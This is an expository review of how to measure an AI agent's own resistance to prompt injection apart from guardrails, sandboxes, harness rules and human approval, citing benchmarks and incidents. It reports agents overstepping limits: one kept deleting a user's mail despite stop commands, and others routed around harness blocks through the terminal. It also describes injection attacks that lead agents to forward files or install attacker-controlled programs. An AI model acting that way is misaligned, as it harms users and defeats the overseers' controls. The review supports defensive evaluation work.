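# Measuring an AI Agent's Own Security When Guardrails, Sandboxes and Human Oversight Are Also Present

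## What belongs to the agent, and what protects it from outside?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. People use agents to handle email, browse the web and write code, and much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers, some of whom want to misuse it. The agent's *intrinsic security* is its tendency to resist attacks and stay within its limits, whatever surrounds it. An *external defence* is any protection outside the agent's stated boundary, such as a filter on its messages or a person who approves its actions. Deployed agents usually rely on both, which makes intrinsic security hard to measure, because a failed attack looks much the same whether the agent resisted it or an external defence stopped it.

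A language model on its own only produces text. The *harness* is the software around it that builds its input, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works as a cycle. The model receives a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and a request from the user. It writes a tool call, naming a tool and its parameters. The tool runs, the harness adds the output to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. All this text shares a single context. Separators mark where the user's words stop and a web page starts, but nothing enforces the difference, so the model can treat text from the web page as an instruction. In *prompt injection*, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting instructions in content the agent reads.

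### One email and five places to stop it

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages, and one message, from an unknown sender, tells the assistant to find the user's private files and forward them to an outside address. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a nearly identical example. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites a real attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker needed only to send one email, and Copilot leaked internal data even though the user had clicked on nothing.

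The model may stop the attack by itself, by treating the planted lines as part of the email, writing the summary and never calling the forwarding tool. The harness can make this more likely by labelling the email as untrusted before the model reads it. It can also withhold the forwarding tool when the task is only to summarise.

A *guardrail* is a filter, classifier or rule that inspects inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them. If it blocks the incoming email, the attack never reaches the model, and nobody learns what the model would have done. If it blocks the forwarding call instead, the result is a *blocked failure*, meaning that the agent did what the attacker wanted but an external defence stopped the effect.

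The *sandbox* is further out. It is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. It may hold none of the private files, or it may block connections to the attacker's server. An email assistant is hard to protect this way because it has to reach a mail server, which will deliver to anyone. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a similar problem in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent. Hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload a user's other files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's web interface for developers. The sandbox didn't block the upload because it had to allow connections to that address.

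The last chance is *human oversight*, meaning review by people who can approve, refuse or stop an agent's actions. The user sees a request to forward three files to an unfamiliar address and clicks "no". Or clicks "yes": users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each prompt the more of them they saw. (Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the 93% alone is weak evidence of carelessness.)

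In all of these cases, no files leave. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes a test's outcome, which is the final state of the environment, from its transcript, which is the full record of what the model wrote and which tools it called. The outcome is the same in every case, and only the transcript shows whether the model made a forwarding call. The usual headline number, the *attack success rate*, is the share of attack attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, or the share of scenarios in which the attacker reaches it within a stated number of attempts. An evaluator who computes it from outcomes counts a blocked forwarding call the same as a refusal.

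### When nobody is attacking

An agent's ability to stay within limits also matters when there is no attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her inbox. Fortune (2026) reported that she told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her mail. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue repeatedly told it to stop and finally had to terminate it from the computer hosting it.

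She said that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, which shortens a long history to fit the model's input. If so, the missing confirmation looks more like a failure of the harness than of the model, since the model can hardly follow an instruction that is no longer in its input. This explanation does not account for the stop commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, as when it uses a credential it happened to find to finish the job. It may make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. A prompt injection may have hijacked it, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it does not currently see in practice. A barrier that blocks the action works the same way in all four cases, but testing the agent itself requires different tests for different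 causes. An injection test needs hostile text, while a test for overeagerness needs an ordinary task with a tempting shortcut, so a good score on one is poor evidence about the other.

Some cases fall between the two. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. Mixed in with routine steps was an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 tries. The attacker's instructions arrived as the user's own request, and Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have followed it. It concludes that only limits on files and network traffic can prevent this. That seems right about the defence, but an evaluator still has to decide whether to count the 24 results as failures by the model. This has to be settled before the test,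 by specifying whose instructions the agent is supposed to distrust.

### Three places to draw the boundary

Security engineers had to decide where a product ends long before language models existed. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, calls the thing under test the "target of evaluation" and lets the evaluation's sponsors choose it. It can be a whole product, part of one, or several together. Everything else is the operational environment. The standard requires separate security objectives for the target and its environment, but evaluators examine only the target and assume that the environment meets its objectives. For example, an operating system can pass its evaluation on the assumption that a firewall sits in front of it, and whether the firewall works is left to another evaluation. The standard allows such assumptions only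 about the environment, and it forbids presenting an evaluation of part of a product as an evaluation of the whole.

For an AI agent there are three natural places to draw the line.

The narrowest boundary around the agent includes only the trained model. This suits a developer who wants to know whether a new round of training helped, or a company choosing between models. But the model cannot be tested as an agent entirely on its own, because it needs a harness to call tools. The evaluator has to supply a minimal one, and this choice slightly affects the result.

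A wider boundary also includes the system prompt and the harness. Anthropic describes this as the ordinary meaning of "agent", so that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. In the email example, the agent now includes the untrusted-content label and any standing instruction never to forward files on instructions contained in an email. The agent may well look more secure than the model alone, but a customer who writes a different harness for the same model does not get the protection this harness adds.

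The widest boundary includes the whole product, with its guardrails, sandbox and approval prompts. It suits the user of the email assistant, who wants to know whether the files will leak and isn't particularly interested in what prevents it. Very little remains outside this boundary, perhaps only the employer's firewall and the mail provider's spam filter.

None of the three boundaries is the correct one. Each suits a different question, but a number measured at one boundary can mislead when applied to another, so it helps to distinguish two kinds of result. A *model-only result* is one that evaluators measure with the external defences under study removed or inactive. The name is slightly loose, because the harness normally stays. A *whole-system result* comes from the agent and its external defences working together. To get from one to the other, researchers use *ablation*, which means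 removing or altering one component and measuring how much the result changes. If the change depends on which model or other defences are present, this is called an *interaction*. Results also depend on the attacks used. A defence that stops a fixed list of old attacks may not stop an *adaptive attack*, which the attacker revises in response to the particular model and defences it faces.

The Common Criteria method certifies a target on the assumption that its environment is sound, so it doesn't need to measure how much of the protection comes from the target and how much from the environment. For agents, that is often the main thing an evaluation has to establish, which makes the Common Criteria less useful for them than for operating systems.

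### Components on the line

A firewall is easy to classify, but four other components are harder. It helps to imagine removing each one while the planted email still reaches the model. If the model would then attempt something different, the component was shaping the agent's behaviour, and if only the consequences would change, it was a barrier.

By this test, a system prompt shapes behaviour, because it works only through the model's inclination to obey it. It is therefore part of the agent, though not part of the trained model, since it is text that an operator can rewrite in a minute.

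A label marking content as untrusted works in the same way, but its protection depends more obviously on both the harness, which applies the label, and the model, which has to heed it. Spotlighting, for example, transforms or delimits outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. How much this helps should be measured for each model. In Claude Code, a detector scans what the agent's tools return and adds a warning only when something looks like an attempted hijack, before the agent reads the result. The detector is a separate component, but it blocks nothing, so any benefit depends on how the agent responds to the warning.

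Some classifiers read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally on the way to its next word. Kale and Vishwanath trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on the activations of six open models just before each model began its reply. One reason to treat such a probe as separate from the model is that the model would write exactly the same words without it. There is a fair argument for calling it part of the model, since it reuses computation the model performs anyway and needs training for each model. A better reason to separate them is that, in applications like those it had trained on, the improved probe flagged a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. The model's activations differed detectably in those cases, but the model still followed the attacker, so crediting the agent with the probe's detections would count the agent's failures as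 successes.

A good probe score also does not prove that the model recognised the attack. In the standard test for such probes, Kale and Vishwanath separated attacked moments from others without any access to the model. They used only seven numbers describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, and scored 0.91 to 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The remaining case is a second model acting as judge. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 stands in for the human approver and rules on risky tool calls before they execute. It sees the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the content the agent has read, because hostile text could manipulate a judge that reads it. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) also stress this weakness in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*. The classifier let through 17%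 of 52 real overeager actions. By the removal test it is a barrier, and would still be one if it ran on the same model as the agent, because it rules only after the agent has attempted the action. However, a refusal goes back to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer path, so the agent's behavior later in the session is partly due to the judge.

The programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic announcement of tests by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models "running auto mode". This is a strong result for the models, harness, detector and judge together, but it does not show how often the models would have complied without the judge.

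### Inner, intrinsic, and layered

Researchers use several sets of terms for this distinction, and they do not match. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) contrasts inner protections, which are constraints on behaviour that come from the agent's alignment, with outer protections, which are architectural constraints on the test environment. A learned classifier fits neither term well. The paper is about agents that hunt for software vulnerabilities and may find it easier to break into the answer key, so its outer protections guard the test itself.

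*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), a study of rule enforcement in a simulated town of agents, calls guardrails "intrinsic" if they shape what the model is disposed to do and "external" if they limit what the agent can do regardless of that disposition. It lists learned classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs as intrinsic, which doesn't fit the definition well, since a classifier that discards a bad output leaves the model's disposition unchanged. The paper seems to group classifiers with training because neither gives a guarantee, in contrast to rules that always hold. Anthropic similarly groups system prompts, classifiers and probes with training under "the model", reasoning that all of them affect only what the agent tends to do. It even describes auto mode, including its judge, as the model layer picking up the slack.

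The Frontier Model Forum instead sorts defences by engineering layer, into the model, system controls, the harness and the tools. It puts training in the model layer and all classifiers, including those that read activations, under system controls. Xiang et al. and Wang et al. sort by the material a defence works on, so a filter that reads text and a probe that reads activations fall into different categories. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) places judge models entirely outside, as "neural" guardrails around the language model, and contrasts them with "symbolic" guardrails that follow fixed rules.

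| | Classifier on inputs or outputs | Classifier on activations | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyland-Wood and colleagues | Intrinsic | No explicit place | Separate kind, analysed together with intrinsic |
| Anthropic | Model | Model | Model |
| Frontier Model Forum | System controls | System controls | Harness |
| Xiang and colleagues | Text level | Model level | Text level |
| Wang and colleagues | Text level | Model level | Text level |

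These schemes work well enough for a company that is deciding what to build and needs to know which defences can fail at random, or one that is dividing up responsibility and needs to know who controls which layer. But they were not meant for assigning credit, and can be badly misleading when used for it. Suppose the email assistant's model writes the forwarding call and an output classifier stops it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues would say that an intrinsic guardrail has held, while the Forum would say that a system control has caught a failure of the model. If an evaluator writes only that the agent's "intrinsic" protections stopped the attack, the reader cannot tell whether the model resisted it or the classifier caught the model's failure. A one-line list of the components inside the boundary, stating whether the classifier is included, would have made this clear.

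## What does a low attack success rate hide?

The attack on the email assistant can fail in at least four ways. The model may refuse, an external defence may block the attack, the model may begin to comply and then stop, or the agent may try to forward the files and make a mistake, such as sending a message with nothing attached. Only refusing and stopping are evidence of the agent's good judgement, and an agent that stops halfway may already have done some damage.

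Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, looked at what lies behind the attack success rate. They tested computer-use agents, which operate a desktop and browser as a person would, by planting instructions in forum posts, chat messages and shared files. In one experiment, which they later extended to newer models, they let agents work through 50 tasks from start to finish and sorted the outcomes by hand. Four of the agents came out like this:

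| Outcome of 50 attacks | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Operator | Operator, checks waved through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 25 | 25 | 5 | 21 |
| Agent identified the attack | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent ignored the planted text | 3 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Agent never reached the planted text | 15 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Agent tried and could not finish | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety or permission check intervened | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 |

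Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 have the same attack success rate, 50%. But Sonnet 3.7 never identified an attack, and 22 of the 25 attacks on it that failed did so because it got lost on the way or could not finish what the attacker wanted. Opus 4.6 identified the attack in all 25 of the attempts that failed against it. Making Sonnet 3.7 better at using a browser would therefore probably have made it less secure.

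OpenAI's Operator had an injection detector and asked the user to confirm critical actions. Liao and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the detector fired, or if the agent asked for confirmation while pursuing the attacker's goal. By this count, which assumes that the user always refuses, 10% of attacks succeeded. When the agent always received permission to continue, as it might from an inattentive user, 42% succeeded. The checks intervened in 33 attacks but seem to have prevented only about 16 from succeeding, since 21 attacks succeeded without the checks and 5 with them. In the other cases, Operator would probably have ignored the planted text or failed to complete the attacker's task anyway. Counting interventions, such as a detector's alarms, can therefore easily overstate how many successful attacks the checks prevent.

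### Security by incompetence

*AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark for agents that call tools, reported that weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between how often injections worked and how often agents went on to complete the attacker's goal.

WASP runs web agents on copies of Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab. The user asks for something simple, such as a comment on an issue that contains an attacker's planted instructions. Combining 21 attacker goals with two user tasks and two styles of injection gives 84 tests. Evtimov and colleagues scored each test twice. A language model judged whether the agent had left the user's task to pursue the attacker's, and a fixed rule checked whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Depending on the agent, between 16% and 86%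 of attacks diverted it, but only 0% to 17% achieved the attacker's goal.

A low rate of completed attacks can be misleading. GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI had trained to give text from tools the lowest priority, never completed an attack when run in a simple tool-calling harness. But 54% of the attacks diverted it, and it finished only 30% of the users' own tasks, which Evtimov and colleagues had chosen to be easy. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, had the highest rates of both diversion and attack completion.

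Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that in nearly half the cases, its first step after reading the injection served the attacker. Sometimes it then returned to the user's task. Often it clicked on irrelevant things while its written reasoning was still about the attacker's goal. They call this "security by incompetence".

Even WASP's lower measure may make the agents look slightly more secure than they are. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that an agent can post the requested comment without reading the description that contains the attack. An agent counted as resisting the attack may therefore never have seen it. In the paper's stronger version of the test, the agent's choice of comment depends on what the description says.

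### What happened as agents improved

If incompetence were the only protection, attacks should succeed more often as agents improve, and some newer results fit this. In the 50-task experiment by Liao and colleagues, the attack success rate rose from 50% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 83% for Claude Opus 4.5, which rarely got lost, then fell back to 50% for Opus 4.6. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a study of coding agents connected to physical equipment, found that attack success against GPT-6 Astra rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort. No model in that study refused anything. However, these totals include harmful requests from the user. For injected instructions alone, the rate stayed between 82% and 91% across all the models and effort levels tested.

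*Invisible Ink Threats* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested injections that ask for something apparently harmless, such as starring a repository or subscribing to a post. These attacks succeeded most often on newer and stronger models, with rates of 75% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 40% for Qwen3.7-Plus and 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, against about 10% for GLM-5V-Turbo. The paper attributes the weaker models' low scores to incompetence. That may not be right, because every agent started at the planted text and an intention to comply counted as a success even if the agent failed to carry it out. Poor execution should therefore have mattered much less than in WASP, so the weaker models would have to have misunderstood the request. GPT-5.1, a strong model, scored about as low as GLM-5V-Turbo, but the paper credits its score to safety training. The score alone cannot show whether a model resisted the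 attack or was too incompetent to follow it.

Other results show the opposite. In a large public competition, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its raw capability. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones resisted better, with attacks succeeding 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successes in 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none in 40 attempts to reproduce well-known older attacks, including WASP's. The models still resisted when the researchers cut the system prompt to almost nothing, which is decent evidence that the resistance came from training.

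Old attacks are a weak test of new models. *ANGLER* (2026) uses an adaptive attacker and measures how often agents engage with planted web content separately from how often they complete the attack. Averaged across models, agents engaged with pop-ups 52% of the time, and the attack succeeded 17% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely engaged with pop-ups and similar distractions (at most 5.4% and 2.3% of the time, respectively), but direct prompt injection still succeeded against each about a third of the time.

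Some attacks probably fail only because the agent is too clumsy to carry them out. A more capable agent would lose that accidental protection, and whether it gained any other would depend on how its developers trained it. A low attack success rate for a weak model is therefore poor evidence of how secure its successor will be.

### Attacks that never took place

An attack can also fail because the test was broken. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) studied Agent Security Bench, a benchmark that scores every run as either a successful or a failed attack and counts crashes as failed attacks. In four of their runs, the model server rejected all 400 requests because of a formatting problem, and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0%.

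They had launched those runs by mistake, and most evaluators would notice a result like that. Partial failures are harder to spot. Among the cases that reached the model Mistral-Nemo-12B in every run, a defence that adds delimiters to the prompt raised the attack success rate from 30.3% to 35.6%. The overall rates didn't show this increase, at 30.5% without the defence and 30.0% with it, because the server rejected 64 to 71 of the 400 cases when the defence was on.

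An agent's attack success rate can also fall because the agent does less. Another defence, which adds instructions to the prompt, cut the same model's rate by about 26 points, but the share of cases in which the agent called any tool fell from 95% to 41%. Of the 110 attacks that the defence stopped in one run, 76 ended without a tool call because the agent wrote out a plan and did nothing. Part of the gain was probably real, since attack success also fell from 33% to 12% among the cases in which the agent still acted. Bounite and Iklassov found no such drop for delimiters on Qwen3.5-9B, where the agent only acted less often.

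A measured attack success rate can also be too high. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a harness that gave Llama 3.1 8B a rate of 62.8%. Correcting faults in how the harness delivered and scored attacks reduced the rate to 0%, even though the model reached the planted text in 41 of 43 attacks. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) notes that Agent Security Bench counts a success whenever the agent calls the harmful tool, even if it also refuses. Between 5% and 28% of the successes the benchmark counted included a refusal. Whether these should count depends on whether the call itself does the harm.

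Several benchmarks now try to account for runs in which the agent never reached the attack or did nothing. Liao and colleagues can place an agent directly at the planted text. On the same 50 tasks, this raised the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 3.7 from 50% to 100%, though they had picked those tasks because attacks on them worked well. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) drops from the denominator any runs in which the agent never reached the attack. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) separately records whether the agent was exposed to the attack and whether it noticed the threat. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) also reports attack success for only the runs in which the agent finished the user's task. This excludes agents that do nothing, but it can leave very few runs. One of the benchmark's 100% figures is based on three cases.

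A simpler check is to give the agent ordinary work. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) tested how well attacks on web applications still work when an agent passes them on, and found that the small differences between agents came from agents failing to carry out tasks. The agent that let fewer attacks through also completed fewer legitimate tasks, and showed no sign of selectively refusing malicious ones.

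### Recording where each attack stopped

None of these corrections separates a refusal by the model from a block by the software around it. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) introduces a method for doing so, called GDA Measurement. A gateway between the harness and the model passes on every request and reply and stores an exact copy of each. The copies show what the harness gave the model, including any warning labels, and what the model tried to do before the harness applied its rules. A judging agent then reads the copies and the attacker's conversation and puts the run into one of four classes.

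The attacks come from another agent, which sends tasks over A2A, a protocol that lets agents work for one another. The attacker has a valid login to the target agent but no direct access to its files or tools. It tries to get the target to install and run a small program that takes commands directly from the attacker. Once the program is running, the target's defences no longer matter, so the target has essentially one chance to refuse. Han used three versions of the attack, which disguise the program as a new tool, a script in need of repair, or a script that grows over several steps. Han ran each version 20 times on every combination of three harnesses (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code) and five proprietary Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.7-Code, for a total of 900 runs.

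| Class | What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | 451 | 50.1% |
| B | The model began the attack and stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| C | The model carried out the attack, but the harness blocked it | 82 | 9.1% |
| D | The attacker obtained sensitive information | 243 | 27.0% |

An ordinary evaluation would report only the 27%. Class C contains the blocked failures, and Han calls its 9% share the interception rate. That figure makes the harness's rules look weaker than they were, because they had nothing to block when the model refused. The model fully carried out the attack in 82 + 243 = 325 runs, and the harness stopped 82 of these, or about 25%. It also follows that the model failed completely in 36% of all runs, not 27%. (Dividing credit more formally takes further assumptions, which a later section covers.)

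Even 25% is low for rules that are supposed to hold regardless of what the model tries to do. Han's captured traffic suggests this is because the model often tried to get the same result another way after a block. For example, when Hermes blocked a file write through its file tool, the model wrote the file through the terminal. If the second route worked, the run ended in class D, so the 25% reflects how runs ended rather than how often a rule fired.

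In one combination, blocking was all that stood between the attacker and the files. With the script-repair attack and Kimi-K2.7-Code, no attack on OpenClaw succeeded in 20 runs, yet the model never refused at the outset. Han reports that OpenClaw blocked behaviour with which the model had already complied. The same model under the same attack lost the files in 35% of runs in Hermes and 100% in Claude Code. A buyer who saw only OpenClaw's 0% might conclude that Kimi-K2.7-Code was safe to use elsewhere. (Twenty runs are also not many: a true rate as high as 16% is within the usual 95% margin.)

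Across all models and attacks, 12% of attacks succeeded in Hermes, 24% in OpenClaw and 45% in Claude Code. The harnesses rank differently by refusal rate, with models refusing 69% of attacks in Hermes, 46% in Claude Code and only 35% in OpenClaw. OpenClaw still had a lower attack success rate than Claude Code because only 37% of the attacks that models did not refuse succeeded there, compared with 83% in Claude Code. These figures are weak evidence of how secure Claude Code is in normal use, because it has no A2A server of its own and Han ran it with other companies' models.

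### Labels that change the model's answer

The five models were the same in every harness, so the difference in refusal rates must have come from what the harnesses sent them. Han found the likely cause in the captured traffic. Hermes adds a header to each A2A message that labels it untrusted and forbids the model from following embedded instructions or disclosing secrets. OpenClaw's header only records where the message came from, and Claude Code adds no header.

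To test this, Han used the new-tool attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused it every time in Hermes, but the attack succeeded 90% and 95% of the time in the other two harnesses. Replacing Hermes's warning with a neutral header raised the success rate from 0% to 60%. When the malicious tool was already installed on a Hermes agent, 95% of attacks succeeded without a label. Adding a label saying that nobody had audited the tool's origin led the model to refuse all of them. Giving the agent a stored record of an earlier successful attack raised the success rate from 0% to 35%, and labelling that record as unverified history brought refusals back to 100%.

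Each condition had 20 runs, and the effects are too large to be chance. But they are probably close to the largest one could find, because Han chose the combination in which the harnesses differed most. In the first comparison, the "neutral" header also describes the message as routine, so the 60% reflects a mild reassurance as well as the loss of the warning. All of these runs were attacks, so they can't show whether a model that sees such labels still accepts honest requests and safe tools.

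The labels also expose a weakness in the four classes. Han's scheme attributes class A to the model, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from refusing everything to losing the files in most runs when one header changed, so its refusals in Hermes were partly due to Hermes. Han lists the provenance label among the harness mechanisms that produce class C, but a label that works makes the model refuse, so the run is counted as class A. Han later puts labels in a separate layer, the "envelope", but doesn't add a class for it.

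Class A is correct if the agent is defined to include the harness, since the agent as a whole did refuse. But it overstates the model's own resistance, and measuring by how much requires rerunning the attacks without the label. *AgentTrap* (2026), a benchmark of malicious add-ons for agents, warns against attributing a block or a success to the model alone, because the framework, tool policy, sandbox and stored memory all affect the outcome.

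There is also no class for incompetence. An agent that tries to install the program and gets it wrong would most naturally fall into class B, or into A if it achieved nothing, and the model would get credit either way. This may not matter much for five recent models asked to write and run short scripts, but it would matter a great deal for the agents in WASP.

### How far to trust the classes

The judging agent ran on DeepSeek-Flash, the same model as the attacker. Han tested it on 90 runs that people had already classified, and it matched their labels on 94% in one round and 93% in another, including every class D run. It then classified each of the full 900 runs twice. The two classifications matched for 806 runs, and a person settled the other 94. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.85 between the two rounds. It equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the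 observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement. This mostly measures the judge's consistency, because a run it misclassifies the same way twice never reaches a person. The comparison with human labels is better evidence, and it supports the count of successful attacks well.

It supports the boundary between B and C less well. Han says that this boundary is not strictly defined and that the two classes are easy to confuse. If the harness blocks a step and the model then refuses to continue, Han's rule puts the run in class C, even though the model might have stopped without the block. The rule is reasonable, but it is a convention, and it affects whether a stopped attack is credited to the model or the harness. If 20 of the 206 runs in these two classes belonged on the other side, the harness's share of stopped attacks would be anywhere from 20%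 to 30% instead of 25%.

A bigger limit on the totals is that Han designed the attacks to spread outcomes across the four classes, so that the method would have something to sort. Real attackers want class D and would adapt to the agent's replies, while Han kept each procedure fixed. But the test harnesses let any agent with a login deliver any task, and a stricter deployment might refuse to deliver many of these attacks. So neither the split of 50, 14, 9 and 27% nor the 25% figure is an estimate of how agents fare in use. The comparisons between harnesses are more informative because each faced the same attacks, although a different set of three attacks could change the size of the gaps and perhaps the ranking.

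## How is an agent tested without its outside protection?

Han left the harness's rules running and worked out from captured traffic what the model had tried to do. An evaluator can instead remove the defences before the attack starts, so that only the agent can stop it. There are four common ways to get a model-only result, and most tests combine several.

The most direct method is to switch the defences off. The email assistant would run with no injection detector, no classifier on its tool calls and no confirmation prompts, and the evaluator would count how often it forwards the files. This requires control over the defences, which often only the developer has, and a test environment that can contain whatever the agent does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems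 during tests. The models were running without the cyber safeguards of the released versions, as is standard in such tests, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

Another way is to record the agent's tool calls without executing them. A forwarding call is then only logged, so no files can leak. But an agent normally needs a tool's reply before it can continue, so the evaluator has to make up a reply to each call.

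The evaluator can also test a single decision by writing out everything the model would have in its context just after it opened the planted email, then asking only for its next output.

Finally, the evaluator can test different models in the same harness. The harness's protections stay in place but are the same for every model, so differences in the results should come from the models, or at least from how well each model works with that harness.

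### Freezing the agent at one decision

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) combines a frozen agent with tool calls that are not executed. Its benchmark, b3, is short for "backbone breaker benchmark", where the backbone is the language model inside an agent.

They argue that a single step can be tested on its own because a model keeps no memory between calls. At step *t*, the model *m* receives a context *C*ₜ from the harness and returns an output *O*ₜ = *m*(*C*ₜ). If an attacker's text gets into *C*ₜ, the model's response depends only on that poisoned context, so a tester can study the response without building the rest of the agent. Leaving out the rest also keeps ordinary software flaws, such as badly set permissions, from affecting the score.

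Bazinska and colleagues test agents with "threat snapshots", each made up of a frozen context, an attacker's goal, the place where the attack text goes and a rule for scoring the output. b3 has ten snapshots. In one, a legal assistant has retrieved a court filing in which an attacker has hidden instructions to email protected witness information to an outside address. In another, someone using a company's messaging assistant tries to make it send all employees an email in the chief executive's name. The attacker types directly into the chat in four snapshots, and in the other six the attack arrives through something the agent reads, such as a web page, a stored memory or the description of a tool.

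Each snapshot comes at three levels of defence. Level 1 has a system prompt with minimal security instructions. Level 2 has a more elaborate prompt and, where relevant, additional harmless material in the context. Level 3 adds a judge to level 1, using the same model that is under test.

Level 3 is not a model-only test, because its judge is a barrier even when it runs on the same model as the agent. Level 3 makes up a third of b3's overall score, but Bazinska and colleagues also report each level separately, so a reader who wants a model-only result can use levels 1 and 2.

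The researchers collected their attacks through a game. Each of 947 players attacked one of seven models and saw a score from 0 to 100 after every attempt, with a score above 75 unlocking the next level. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 (5.6%) succeeded. The researchers then replayed every successful attack on all seven models and kept the seven best for each of the 10 snapshots at each of the three levels, or 210 attacks in total. These had an average score of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the weaker attacks they released publicly. They withheld the strong attacks to limit misuse and to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the benchmark.

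A model under test faces all 21 attacks on a snapshot at each of the three levels, five times each. Its vulnerability score is

*V* = (1/30) Σ (1/21) Σ (1/5) Σ *s*,

where the sums run over the 30 combinations of snapshot and level, the 21 attacks and the five repeats, and *s* is the score of one output. This is simply the average of 3,150 scores, and lower is better. For the chief executive's email, *s* measures how closely the sender, recipient and body in the tool call match what the attacker wanted. Nothing is ever sent. Partial matches earn partial scores, so a *V* of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of attacks succeeded.

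Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models, some both with and without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the most secure. Reasoning made most models more secure, but not Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, two of the smallest. Without reasoning, larger models were no more secure than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th. The best and worst models were much the same at all three levels, but the ranking changed with the type of attack. A company choosing a model should therefore look at the attacks its agent is likely to face.

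The ranking also depends on how good the attacks are. When the researchers built ten new snapshots and had a model adapt the attacks to them, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. When they adapted those attacks back to the original snapshots, the correlation was only 0.57. The published error margins don't include this uncertainty, because they reflect only how much a model's answers vary when the same attack is repeated.

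b3 has no measure of usefulness, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. That probably doesn't explain the top of the ranking, given that more capable models generally did better.

### What a single step leaves out

A snapshot starts after the attack has reached the model, so it can't show how often a search would have retrieved the poisoned court filing, as Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't show what the agent would have done next. In Han's experiment, the model began the attack and then stopped by itself in 14% of runs, and a single-step test might count many of those runs as failures. Han also saw models try another route after a block, which a single-step test would miss.

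Some attacks need several steps. Bazinska and colleagues propose representing such an attack as a chain of snapshots and using the lowest score in the chain as a lower bound on the risk, since an attacker may have other routes. But for a single pass through one chain, the lowest score is closer to an upper bound. If two independent steps each work half the time, both work only a quarter of the time. The true risk could therefore be above or below the lowest score.

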